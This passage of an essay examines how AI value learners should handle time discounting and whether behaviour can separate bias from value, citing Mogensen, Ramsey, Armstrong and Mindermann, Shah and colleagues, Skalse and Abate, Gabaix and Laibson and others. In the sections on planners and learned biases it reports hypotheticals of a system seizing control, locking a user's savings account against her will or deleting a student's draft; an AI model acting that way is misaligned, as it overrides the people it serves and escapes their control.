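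Mogensen then finds limits that Parfit hadn't mentioned. At 1.5 per cent a year, the rate the economist William Nordhaus used in his work on climate change, a person living 500 years from now has a weight of 1/1,710. If strangers alive today can't count for more than our descendants, someone who accepts that weight must value a benefit to themselves at least as much as the same benefit to all of 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen finds this "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". Kinship also gives us no reason to prefer strangers who live sooner. Many people in rich countries are unrelated both to the poor of today's developing countries and to those who will live there later, so they should use a rate of zero when choosing between development aid now and lower emissions for the sake of later inhabitants. And since everyone has different relatives, no single rate applies to everyone.

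Some decisions, such as those on climate policy, are for the whole world to make, and Mogensen suggests that humanity can have reasons of partiality as a group. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a girl called Zoya are drowning, and the two mothers can save exactly two of them by working together. Neither mother cares more about the other's child than about Zoya. Even so, the mothers together have most reason to save their own two children. In the same way, everyone alive today may together have reason to put the next generation first.

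This gives the world a shared discount rate and leaves no unrelated strangers among future people, but it doesn't remove the limit on how low their weight can go. There may be no outsiders to humanity now, but we could have discovered people living on another planet, and the fact that we happen not to have shouldn't let us discount our descendants more steeply. Mogensen thinks the weight should probably never fall below 1/500, which a constant rate of 1.5 per cent would reach after about 420 years.

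That figure is a judgement rather than a calculation. Mogensen also says that, according to common sense, a parent may buy their child an expensive present even when the money could help children in extreme poverty, which means giving their child hundreds or thousands of times more weight than a stranger. By that standard, 1/1,710 isn't obviously excessive. But he thinks parents are permitted to show this much partiality and required to show much less. If so, a parent would be free to give remote descendants far more weight than most people do, though perhaps not quite as much as their own children.

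Kinship is the best argument for unequal weights, and an assistant that helps someone write a will should respect it, as a solicitor would. It is much less clear that family ties justify unequal weights when a system acts for millions of people. Mogensen himself notes that no group is a child's parent, and he leaves open how a parent's reasons become the group's. Sidgwick's more modest defence of partiality doesn't need this step. He thought people should mostly look after those close to them because that is usually the best way to promote everyone's good. That reason would be weaker for a system that could help distant people just as effectively.

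### What the living would have to give up

Ramsey calculated that if later people count equally, a nation should save far more than anyone would normally suggest. He assumed that enjoyment has a highest obtainable level, which he called Bliss. Under his rule, the rate of saving multiplied by the value of an extra pound spent should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment.

John Maynard Keynes gave Frank Ramsey a simple way to explain the best rate of saving. Suppose a family saves £300 a year. If it spends £1 of that instead, it reaches every later stage of its progress 1/300 of a year late. It therefore loses 1/300 of a year of Bliss, Ramsey's term for the highest attainable level of enjoyment, and lives that time at its present level instead. At the best rate of saving, this loss equals the pleasure the extra pound brings.

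In Ramsey's illustration, Bliss is worth 8 units a year and spending £200 a year is worth 3. A family that earns £500, spends £200 and saves £300 is 5 units a year short of Bliss. If it spends another pound, the resulting delay in reaching Bliss loses it 5/300, or 1/60, of a unit. The extra pound of spending is also worth about 1/60 of a unit, so the family should save 60 per cent of its income. The economist Kenneth Arrow later calculated a savings rate of at least two-thirds for a society with no pure time preference and no end date. Mogensen reports that Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

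These figures depend on strong assumptions. Ramsey assumed that society lasts for ever, its population stays constant and no war or earthquake destroys its savings. He thought population growth would be a reason to save even more, while inventions could be a reason to save more or less. Economists can also get a lower figure by assuming that extra money matters much less to rich people, or that technology will make later generations rich anyway. But in Ramsey's illustration, the value of extra money already falls quickly as income rises. Going from £200 to £300 adds as much enjoyment as going from £2,000 to £5,000, and the family still has to save more than half its income.

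Greene mentions a difficulty that the economist Tjalling Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Someone who lives forever and whose savings keep growing can always do better by waiting another year, so they never spend anything. Greene would allow a very slight preference for the near future in that case. Designers of a system that manages resources with no end date would also need an answer to this problem.

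Even if we discount for kinship, with a minimum weight of 1/500, a policy can still demand a great deal from people alive today if, for each living person who loses, more than 500 future people gain as much. Mogensen concludes that perhaps we should just accept very large sacrifices.

A limit on sacrifice would address Arrow's worry more directly than a discount rate. Common-sense morality lets people favour themselves to some extent, whether the people they could help live now or in 2300. A designer could therefore cap the sacrifice the system requires of anyone while still counting everyone equally. Discounting is a worse solution because it also justifies skipping cheap precautions. If spending $10 today would stop a waste store from poisoning someone in 2500, the living couldn't object that the cost is too great, but a steep enough discount rate would still count against paying it. However,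 the designers would have to choose the cap, and the principle of equal weight doesn't determine where to set it.

### Whose ethics the system would follow

Designers who build in equal weights can also be accused of replacing the public's ethics with their own. Nordhaus made a similar complaint about Stern, whose refusal to discount he traced to "the British utilitarian tradition". Mogensen answers that John Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism, also saw no grounds for pure time preference. So people with very different moral theories can agree on the point, but the public hasn't agreed to it, and not all economists have either. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) presents it as a dispute with Ramsey on one side and Arrow on the other.

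Sidgwick thought a philosopher's job was to tell people what they ought to think, even where common sense disagrees. This is harmless in a book because readers can reject the philosopher's conclusion, but they have less chance to reject it when a system acts on it.

Defenders of equal weight can reply that taking the weights from living people is also an ethical choice, and one that gives future people no say. They are right that designers can't stay neutral, but this doesn't prove that equal weight is correct. Even if it is, someone must still decide who may put it into effect. A person can believe that a parliament is wrong to neglect the twenty-fourth century and also believe that an AI system should obey the parliament. For a system with real power over public decisions, the safer course would be to publish the weights, show what follows from equal and unequal ones, and leave the choice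 to people who can be voted out. This gives up part of the original claim that future people should get equal weight whatever preferences say, since living people's preferences would then determine which weights are used, though not which are right.

### What the system would learn and what its designers would supply

A system built on this view would score each action by adding up the expected gains and losses in well-being for everyone affected, including people not yet born. It would learn from people what makes their lives go well or badly. If its designers accepted impartiality but not temporal neutrality, it would also learn how each user wants to spread benefits over their own life. The designers would supply the rule that nobody's well-being counts for less because of when they live, and any limit on sacrifice. They would also have to decide whether it is better for more people to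 exist, since giving everyone equal weight doesn't settle that.

People born in 2280 have left no records to learn from, so the system would have to estimate what is good for them from people alive now. Present preferences would no longer decide how much each person counts, but they would still be evidence of what helps people. Errors in inferring them would therefore be more serious. An algorithm that ignored the gym-goer's discounting wrongly concluded that exercise wasn't worth the effort. A system that made the same mistake about health in general would apply it to every later generation at full weight.

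## Can behaviour alone separate a bias from a value?

Suppose you have promised to clean the house, but a friend invites you to a party and you can't resist. In an interview for *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), Owain Evans, who helped design the algorithm for the walk to lunch, asked, "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?" He thought it difficult, or even impossible in general, to tell which actions come from people's values and which from their biases.

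The four positions on impatience disagree about what a system should do with someone's present bias, but the system also has to find out whether the person is present-biased. Several proofs show that there are limits to how much it can learn about this from behaviour, and all the known ways around those limits require assuming something about the person in advance.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a reward function plus a planner, which contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help. The observer only has to infer the planner and the reward function from this behaviour.

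Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour. Such a planner is psychologically absurd, but observing the person's behaviour can't rule it out.

Researchers already knew about milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change anyone's choices, so failing to detect it does no harm. Other ambiguities about a perfectly rational person disappear once an observer has seen that person act in enough environments, but no number of environments removes the ambiguity between planner and reward.

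The woman who spent her $300 on nine paydays out of twelve illustrates this for impatience. Suppose the observer knows that she spends 75 per cent of the time. If she is noisily rational with α = 1, spending must look better to her than saving by about 1.1 at the moment she chooses. At least three explanations could account for that difference.

| Explanation | Value of spending | Value of saving | How she chooses | What would help her |
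|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers to spend | 3 | 1.9 | Usually takes the better option | Spending |
| She prefers to save but is present-biased | 3 | 3.8 | Halves later benefits, then usually takes what looks better | Saving |
| She dislikes both, and spending more | −3 | −1.9 | Usually takes the worse option | Saving |

The other explanations can still account for her January resolution with a small addition, even though it seems to support the explanation that she is present-biased. A reward function can also give a value to making resolutions, or to pleasing the sister who suggested this one.

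An assistant that picks the wrong explanation can do a lot of damage. Suppose saving and spending could each be worth anything from −1 to 1. If the assistant always helps a person save, the worst case is that saving is worth −1 and spending 1, so she loses 2 units. If it tosses a coin to decide which to help with, its expected loss in the worst case is 1, and no other rule does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

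### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't separate a bias from a value by choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour, as scientists usually do when too many explanations fit the evidence. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

Start with the simplest explanation of the woman's behaviour, whatever that is. It contains a planner and a reward function, so one more line of code, which runs the planner on the reward function, will produce a full description of what she does. A few more lines will turn that description into any of these explanations:

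- She wants nothing, and her planner is a fixed list of habits.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner always picks what she wants most.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner always picks what she wants least.

Each of these is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest possible explanation. But none of them is useful to an assistant, because it would have no goal to pursue if she wants nothing, and no mistakes to correct if she wants exactly what she does.

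An explanation with the opposite reward function is also about as simple as the correct one, and it predicts the same behaviour. It puts a minus sign in front of the reward function and has the planner reverse the sign again before planning. The two changes cancel out, but an assistant that used the negated reward function would aim for whatever she valued least.

The proof assumes a programming language in which the code for these small operations is short. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

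Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic explanation is more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to state the size of every bias in every situation. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If so, a system that prefers simple explanations would favour the wrong ones. They present this argument as a conjecture, but what they do prove is enough to show that simplicity can't identify the correct explanation.

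Absurd explanations of impatience are the smaller problem, because designers can rule them out. Nobody who builds a budgeting assistant will take seriously the idea that its user hates everything she buys. But she may prefer to spend, or she may prefer to save but be present-biased, and both explanations are sensible. A preference for simpler explanations slightly favours the first, because it doesn't need a β in the planner.

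People constantly judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't by themselves establish what ought to be.

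The choice of assumption matters more when the system has power over the person. In the same framework, a system that attributes someone's behaviour to an irrational planner can score better by taking control and making the person act on the inferred reward function. If it attributed the woman's spending to present bias, locking her account against her will would count as an improvement. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination.

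### Learning the bias from data

Instead of assuming a particular bias, designers could try to have the system learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), partly because assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete his draft so that he can write it again.

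The simulated agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, looked only a few steps ahead, or were too confident or too cautious about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version that made random errors.

A neural network had to learn how an agent turned rewards into moves. In the most successful method for hyperbolic discounters, it received 8,000 demonstrations, and for 7,000 of them the researchers also told it the true rewards. It used these to learn the agent's planner, and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The researchers scored each method by how much of the possible reward someone would collect by acting perfectly on the rewards it had inferred. These are the results for noisy naive discounters:

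| How the system modelled the agent | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 98.5% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 77.3% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a near-rational planner | 75.8% |
| Assumed perfect rationality | 52.8% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

Shah and colleagues also tried alternating between learning the planner and learning the rewards. This scored 82.5 per cent when the planner started out near-rational and −8.3 per cent when it didn't. So when the system had no known rewards to learn from, it needed some assumption that agents are fairly good at getting what they want.

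The method that scored 2.6 per cent was also the best at predicting the agents' moves. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 68.5 per cent of the noisy naive agents' moves, compared with 60.4 per cent for the method that recovered nearly all the reward. We would expect this from the theorem, because a system can find a planner and a reward function that together fit the behaviour even though the reward function is wrong.

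Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the bias was smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which was only an approximate planner. For perfectly rational agents, the network recovered about 87 per cent of the reward, while an exact planner recovered 98 per cent. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic for noisy naive discounters, because the exact planner assumed a rational agent and recovered only 47.7 per cent of the reward for these discounters.

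Better neural networks would reduce the loss, but they wouldn't replace the 7,000 tasks with known rewards. Researchers know the rewards in a simulation because they choose them, but with a real person, somebody would have to know how much she values her savings, which the four positions disagree about, before the system could learn how impatience distorts her choices. The method also assumes that people plan the same way across similar tasks, but someone may be patient about money and impatient about cigarettes.

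Researchers can partly separate a bias from a value by giving people a known goal. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, set four known goals, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and used the feedback to estimate how noisy a person's choices were. This improved what the system later learned about unknown goals, even when the person had systematic biases. Overestimating people's rationality did much more harm than underestimating it. But a single figure for noise doesn't show which way someone errs, and a person who collects points in a game because a researcher asked them to isn't giving up anything they crave, so their play would reveal little about β.

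### When the discount function is already known

Suppose a system knows the woman's discount function exactly, including that she halves the value of anything that comes later. To correct her present bias, it would still have to infer her rewards from her behaviour and work out what she would do without the halving. Skalse and Abate prove that her behaviour leaves too much uncertainty about her rewards for this to work.

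When she decides on payday, saving looks worth 1.9 to her. She may value having the money later at 3.8 and discount it by half. Or perhaps the transfer itself gives her 1.9 units of immediate satisfaction, and having the money later adds nothing. Both accounts use the correct discount function and predict that she will save a quarter of the time.

The two explanations lead to opposite advice once the system removes the halving. If she values the money, saving is worth 3.8 and spending is worth 3, so she should save. If she enjoys the transfer, saving is still worth only 1.9, so she should spend.

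Watching how she eventually uses the savings wouldn't settle the matter. If she takes a holiday instead of repairing the roof, we learn that she prefers the holiday, but not how much better either is than having no savings.

Skalse and Abate describe this ambiguity precisely for noisy agents who are naive or sophisticated. Let Q(s, a) be the value a person sees in taking action a in situation s. Behaviour shows only how actions in the same situation compare, so it can't distinguish Q(s, a) from Q(s, a) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is any amount that depends only on the situation. In the example, we take 3.8 from everything she might do with the savings and add half of that, 1.9, to the transfer. Her behaviour stays the same because she halves later benefits. For someone who didn't, we would have to add the full 3.8 to keep behaviour the same. Whether an adjustment changes behaviour therefore depends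 on the discount function.

By their broadest theorem, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under the person's discount function but different behaviour under the new discount function. This holds if the setting is episodic (it always ends within a fixed number of steps), the person's actions affect which situations they reach, and the two discount functions differ in the ratio d(1)/d(0), the weight of the next step relative to the present. The theorem applies to naive, sophisticated and resolute agents, even with unlimited data.

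A correction for present bias always meets the condition on discounting. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the ratio of the next step's weight to the current step's is βδ before the correction and δ afterwards, so it changes whenever β is below 1. With hyperbolic discounting, the ratio goes from 1/(1 + k) to 1. If two discount functions give the next step the same weight and differ only at longer delays, a weaker theorem shows that the problem arises in some environments.

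The theorem doesn't establish how plausible the alternative reward function is. It would be a little odd for the woman to enjoy transferring money she didn't want. Designers could exclude that possibility by assuming that people value savings only for what the money will buy. Evans and his colleagues made a similar assumption when they attached value to the restaurants but not to the route. That is reasonable for a walk to lunch, but many people are proud of saving and some enjoy going to the gym, so such assumptions would often be wrong in ordinary life.

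### What economists can identify with more structure

Economists have the same problem when they estimate discount functions from choices. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) study people who foresee their own present bias. They prove that for any β and δ, some set of utilities makes the model fit the data perfectly.

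Their solution is an exclusion restriction, which rules out one possible reason for a difference in behaviour. The analyst looks for two situations in which an option has the same immediate benefit but different later consequences. If a person chooses differently in the two, the later consequences must be the reason.

For example, the woman's employer might offer to double whatever she saves this month. The offer doesn't change how much she enjoys spending or making the transfer. If she values the money, and twice as much is worth twice as much to her, saving will look worth 3.8 on payday instead of 1.9, and she will save 69 per cent of the time. If she only enjoys making the transfer, she will still save 25 per cent of the time.

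The analyst can't infer β from the offer, though, because someone who values the money less but doesn't halve it would respond in the same way. Abbring and colleagues show that the analyst needs at least two restrictions and three periods to separate β from δ. In the middle period, the person gives the last period a weight of βδ, so the analyst can use a restriction there to find βδ. In the first period, the other two periods are both in the future, so their relative weight depends on δ alone.

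The restrictions become polynomial equations in β and δ, which can have more than one solution. Abbring and colleagues applied the method to margarine purchases, with 120 combinations of prices and brand loyalty. With that many combinations, two restrictions could leave up to 14,400 possible pairs of β and δ. The data provided about 3,400 restrictions, so the analyst could narrow the possibilities much further.

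They chose margarine because a rival brand's price today doesn't affect how much a shopper enjoys her usual brand, but it does help predict what the rival will cost next time. An earlier study of the same data assumed exponential discounting and estimated a weekly discount factor (δ) of 0.41. At that rate, a benefit ten weeks away would count for about 1/7,500 as much as the same benefit today. Such extreme impatience is implausible, so the estimate probably shows that shoppers don't think ahead about margarine. An exclusion restriction can show how strongly people respond to the future, but not whether a weak response comes from impatience or inattention.

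Abbring and colleagues also found that the product βδ is much easier to estimate than β or δ separately, but correcting present bias requires the separate figures. Suppose an analyst knows that βδ is 0.86 a year. If β is 0.9, δ is about 0.956, and after correction a benefit twenty years away has a weight of 40 per cent. If β is 1, there is no present bias to correct, δ is 0.86, and the same benefit has a weight of 5 per cent.

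Data on when people finish tasks reveal even less. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider someone who must complete a task by a deadline. The net benefit of doing it varies at random from day to day, with the same odds each day. They prove that people who haven't yet done the task become more likely to do it as the deadline approaches, whatever their β and δ. They also prove that any record in which this likelihood never falls is consistent with any β and δ, given suitable odds for the net benefit, as long as the person is either sophisticated or fully naive.

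Suppose people have three days to complete a form. On the first day 37.5 per cent of them do it, on the second day half of the rest do it, and everyone else does it on the third. Patient people would behave like this if the effort on any day were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. On the second day, each of them expects an effort of 5 if she waits, so she does the form if it would take less than that. On the first day, she expects an effort of only 3.75 if she waits, because the second day might be easy, so she does the form only if it would take less than 3.75.

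A naive person with a β of 0.5 could leave the same record. Suppose the effort is 1 on 37.5 per cent of days, 2 on 12.5 per cent and 10 on the rest. On the first day, she expects an effort of about 3.4 if she waits, which feels like 1.7, so she fills in the form only if the effort is 1. On the second day, she expects an effort of about 5.6 if she waits, which feels like 2.8, so she also fills it in if the effort is 2. An assistant that saw either person rushing to meet the deadline couldn't tell whether she had been procrastinating or sensibly waiting for an easy day.

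In an earlier version of the paper, Heidhues and Strack (2019) show that the analyst can narrow the range of possible time preferences by also learning how well off the person expects to be if they delay the task. An assistant might estimate this by asking how much she would pay someone to take over the form.

Stronger assumptions can produce stronger results. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, want automated investment advisers to learn clients' preferences from their past decisions. They give conditions under which a client's investment and spending plan reveals both her utilities and a very general discount function. But they assume that the plan is optimal, and they attach each discount weight to a calendar date, so the client never has a reason to abandon her first plan. These assumptions may suit a pension fund with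 strict rules, but they don't help with someone who keeps breaking her plans.

### What mistakes can reveal

Some mistakes make people easier to understand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two assumptions about how people learn what they like, such as when someone tries different kinds of film.

One assumption is that the person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best in each situation, but may learn nothing about the others. Someone who watches thrillers every night may love thrillers and hate comedies, or may like both equally.

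The other assumption is that the person gradually comes to choose in a noisily rational way, so they keep making some mistakes, mostly small ones. If they end up choosing thrillers 73 per cent of the time and comedies 27 per cent, and α is 1, thrillers must be worth 1 unit more than comedies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, an observer can recover the whole reward function, apart from a constant, by counting how often the person takes each action.

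A known bias can help in a similar way. On the walk to lunch, the naive discounter's stop for donuts showed that the cafe was worth between 14 and 20, whereas someone who didn't discount and went straight to the cafe would show only that it was worth more than 10. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan put this idea in the title of their 2019 paper, *Irrationality can help reward inference*. Skalse and Abate list it among the few works on inverse reinforcement learning that consider hyperbolic discounting.

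All of this depends on knowing what kind of mistake the person makes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume no discounting, so their method would treat the woman's lapses as a preference for spending.

### What each position has to assume

To correct present bias, designers have to assume that people's values are the ones they act on when a temptation is still some way off, and so treat β as part of the planner. They also have to make an assumption about which outcomes people value, such as that saving is worth only what the money will buy. Otherwise, the ambiguity Skalse and Abate describe could lead designers to correct in the wrong direction.

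A system that respects impatience doesn't have to divide behaviour into values and mistakes, but its designers still make the normative assumption that the system should serve what a person chooses.

Designers who rely on considered judgement have to treat some statements as better evidence than purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a statement as just another kind of behaviour, which any reward function can fit. Someone therefore has to decide that the woman's calm answer reveals her values and isn't, say, an attempt to sound responsible.

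Designers who give future people the same weight as present people choose that weighting on ethical grounds, but they still have to learn from people who discount the future how good or bad each outcome is. The theorem therefore applies to them as much as to designers who want to correct present bias.

### Evidence that would narrow the gap

Once designers have made their assumptions, better data can help them distinguish between explanations of a person's behaviour. Suppose the woman's employer doubles her savings in some months, and in others the assistant asks her to decide a month before payday and holds her to her answer. With the same numbers as before, three explanations that predict the same saving rate on an ordinary payday predict different rates for these months.

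| Explanation | Ordinary payday | Savings doubled | Decided a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers to spend and has no present bias | 25% | 69% | 25% |
| She values the money but is present-biased | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| She enjoys the act of saving and is present-biased | 25% | 25% | 37% |

The assistant would have to check that her circumstances hadn't changed during the month. People may change their minds because they have run short of cash, as Callender's Nigerian example showed, so the assistant would need to know about her income and bills as well as her choices.

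Abbring and colleagues suggest also looking at whether people will restrict their own future choices without getting anything for it now. If the woman pays for a lock on her savings account, she probably expects to be tempted. If she doesn't, she may have no present bias, or she may not realise she has one.

Evidence about how people reach their decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who matches Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her move is the same, but anyone who could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob would know which she wanted. Similarly, it would help to know whether the woman thinks about her savings plan before she buys something. But researchers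 would first have to work out which thoughts a pattern of brain activity represents, which also requires assumptions.

None of this evidence could exclude the negative of each explanation, because the negative would predict the same percentages in every column. Designers have to rule it out by assumption, and few people would object to that. If the woman saved on 60 per cent of paydays when she decided a month ahead and on 25 per cent when she decided on the day, people would find it harder to agree on which decision the assistant should help her carry out.

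## Is hyperbolic choice a preference or a response to uncertainty?

Every explanation so far attributes the woman's lapses to what she wants and how well she resists temptation. People can also make the same choices because they doubt they will ever collect the later reward, can't tell how good it will be, or find the calculation too hard. Hyperbolic choices with one of these causes reflect neither a preference for the present nor a failure of self-control, so an assistant would be wrong simply to respect them or simply to correct them.

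### Doubts about collecting

Suppose a person has no time preference, but a promised reward may fall through while they wait. A borrower may default, or the shop that issued a voucher may close. If this risk has a constant rate λ, called the hazard rate, the probability that the reward is still available after time t is e^(−λt). Someone who weights rewards by that probability discounts exponentially.

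In 1998 Peter Sozou proved that this changes if the person doesn't know λ. In the version that Moore and colleagues give, the person thinks small hazards are likelier than large ones and assigns them the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). This is an exponential distribution with mean k. The weight on a reward at time t is then the average of e^(−λt) over every possible λ:

d(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ,

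where both integrals run from 0 to infinity. The integral of e^(−cλ) over that range is 1/c, so

d(t) = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is exactly the hyperbola, but k now measures the average risk instead of impatience. (Someone who was certain that λ equalled k would discount by e^(−k) per period, which is the older approximation that γ_safe improved on.)

The curve flattens because a reward that has survived a long wait probably wasn't very risky. After a wait of t, the person's average estimate of the hazard has fallen from k to k/(1 + kt). If k is 0.1 a year, the estimate starts at 10 per cent a year and falls to 5 per cent after ten years.

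For the same reason, this person needn't break any plans. With k = 1 per day, the person today prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. If both payments are still on offer on day 30, the estimated hazard has fallen to 1/31 per day, so the $110 is worth 110/(1 + 1/31), or about $106.56, to the person, who still waits. An ordinary hyperbolic discounter would value it at $55 and switch to the $100. Sozou's person would switch only if they treated the offer on day 30 as a new one from a stranger.

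Sozou's account therefore explains why impatience declines with the length of the wait, but it explains broken resolutions less well, because the gym-goer who leaves isn't worried that the benefits of exercise will fail to arrive.

Cavatorta and Groom (2019) separate doubts about payment from pure time preference, which suggests a test. If everyone agrees that the later payment is guaranteed, the doubts should disappear, but a hyperbolic time preference would remain.

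A value learner built on Sozou's explanation should still discount for risk, as the person does, but with an updated estimate of that risk. With k = 0.1 a year, the woman gives a benefit twenty years away a weight of one-third. If her bank account is insured and the true risk of losing the money is a steady 1 per cent a year, the weight should be e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent. Removing all discounting would raise it to 100 per cent, which ignores a real risk. The assistant should also ask her before it settles on 1 per cent, because she may know of a risk that deposit insurance doesn't cover, such as her brother wanting to borrow the money.

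### Blurred forecasts

Twenty years after he used β to describe present bias, David Laibson proposed a rival explanation with Xavier Gabaix. *Myopia and Discounting* (2017) models someone who cares equally about all dates and trusts that rewards will arrive, but can't tell precisely how good they will be.

When this person imagines a reward t periods away, they get an impression s that is right on average but contains random error. The variance of the error is σ_ε²t, so it doubles when the reward is twice as far away. The person also knows that rewards of this kind are worth μ on average, with variance σ_u². Bayes' rule combines the impression with this background knowledge:

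best guess = μ + D(t) × (s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ_ε²/σ_u².

If μ is 0, the person's guesses about a reward truly worth u will average u/(1 + αt), so they will choose like a hyperbolic discounter even though they don't discount future rewards. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fitted a standard choice model to this person's decisions would recover D(t) and mistake it for a discount function.

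They give the example of a driver who sees a pothole ahead. Hitting it would lower her utility by 4 units, while steering around it now would lower it by 2. The average pothole causes a loss of 1, with a variance of 1, and her estimate from this distance has an error variance of 9. She therefore gives a tenth of the weight to what she sees and the rest to the average, so she expects, on average, a loss of 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3. Because this is less than 2, she drives on and hits the pothole, but nobody would infer from this that she didn't care about the next few seconds.

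Blurred forecasts can also make a distant bad event look attractive, which ordinary discounting can't do. The guesses move towards μ as the event gets further away, and μ may not be zero. With μ = 1 and α = 0.1, an event truly worth −1 looks mildly attractive, on average, from more than ten periods away. Someone forecasting this way might cheerfully agree in March to give a talk in October that an ordinary discounter would still see as a small nuisance.

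These people reverse their preferences too. When the earlier reward is close, they see it clearly while the later one is still blurred, so they often switch to the earlier one. But they never want to bind themselves in advance, because they expect to know more by the time they choose.

Gabaix and Laibson collect a good deal of supporting evidence. In one experiment, monkeys discounted rewards by 10 per cent a second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a task that resembled foraging. People who had an hour to think before dividing work between now and later chose more patiently. When researchers explained to older Americans how Social Security payments rise with later retirement, labour supply rose by four percentage points over the next year. The retirement result is the most convincing because the workers received only information. Gabaix and Laibson also cite findings that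 alcohol and mental overload make people more impatient, but both could weaken self-control as easily as foresight.

Gabaix and Laibson's account explains less well the case of a man who has been trying to quit smoking for twenty years, because he has had plenty of practice at predicting how he will feel tomorrow about tonight's cigarette. They accept that present bias exists alongside the mechanism they describe.

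If poor foresight is the cause, a value learner should supply the missing forecast and then follow the person's choice. For the woman, the forecast should include what life at seventy would be like with and without her savings, since she may know how much they will grow to and still have little idea of this. Locking the account would be a mistake because it would stop her from acting on what she learns later.

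### The same sums without the wait

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked 500 people 18 questions about delayed money, such as how much now would be as good as $50 in twelve months. The same people also answered 18 matching questions, called atemporal mirrors, which kept the arithmetic but involved money they could receive straight away. For example, they might be asked for the value of $50 after it had shrunk by 4 per cent twelve times in a row. The correct answer is $30.64, and people who got it wrong could lose real money.

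People's answers were too low after a few shrinkings and too high after many. Suppose someone values the $50 at $45 after one shrinking, when it is worth $48, and at $10 after 84 shrinkings, when it is worth $1.62. If each shrinking were a month of waiting, the first answer would imply that a reward keeps 28 per cent of its value each year, and the second that it keeps 79 per cent. This looks like hyperbolic discounting, but it results only from guessing too close to the middle.

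With real delays, people's implied annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the mirrors it fell by 4.8 points, or 86 per cent as much. People's answers to the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.34, which is high for this field. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the mirrors, they got a δ of 0.96, the correct value, but a β of 0.85, even though the mirrors involved no delay.

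Enke and colleagues found the same thing in two other ways. First, they asked 645 people questions about delayed money, repeated some of the questions, and asked how sure people were of each answer. People had some doubt about 75 per cent of their answers and answered 60 per cent of the repeated questions differently. Among answers with no sign of doubt or inconsistency, impatience declined only a tenth as steeply as among the rest. Second, they made the questions harder by writing either the payments or the dates as arithmetic, such as (4×8/2) + (8×9/2) − 12 for $40, and setting a limit of 25 seconds. People's choices became more hyperbolic.

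These results are also evidence that doubts about payment aren't the full explanation. Enke and colleagues told people to assume that the delayed money carried no risk. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with real food-delivery vouchers, which appeared in people's accounts within ten hours regardless of when they became valid. People may still bring their everyday caution into an experiment, but that can't explain the mirror results.

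Critics of the mirror method have focused on an earlier study in which Oprea used it for gambles. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) points out that 75 per cent of his subjects made mistakes on the comprehension questions, and argues that these subjects produced the result. *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea, 2025) answers that the pattern persists among the other 25 per cent when measured by the mean instead of the median. If the critics are right, mirrors are weaker evidence about the thinking of careful people. But confused people take part in ordinary discounting experiments too, so the estimates of β from those experiments would still be unreliable.

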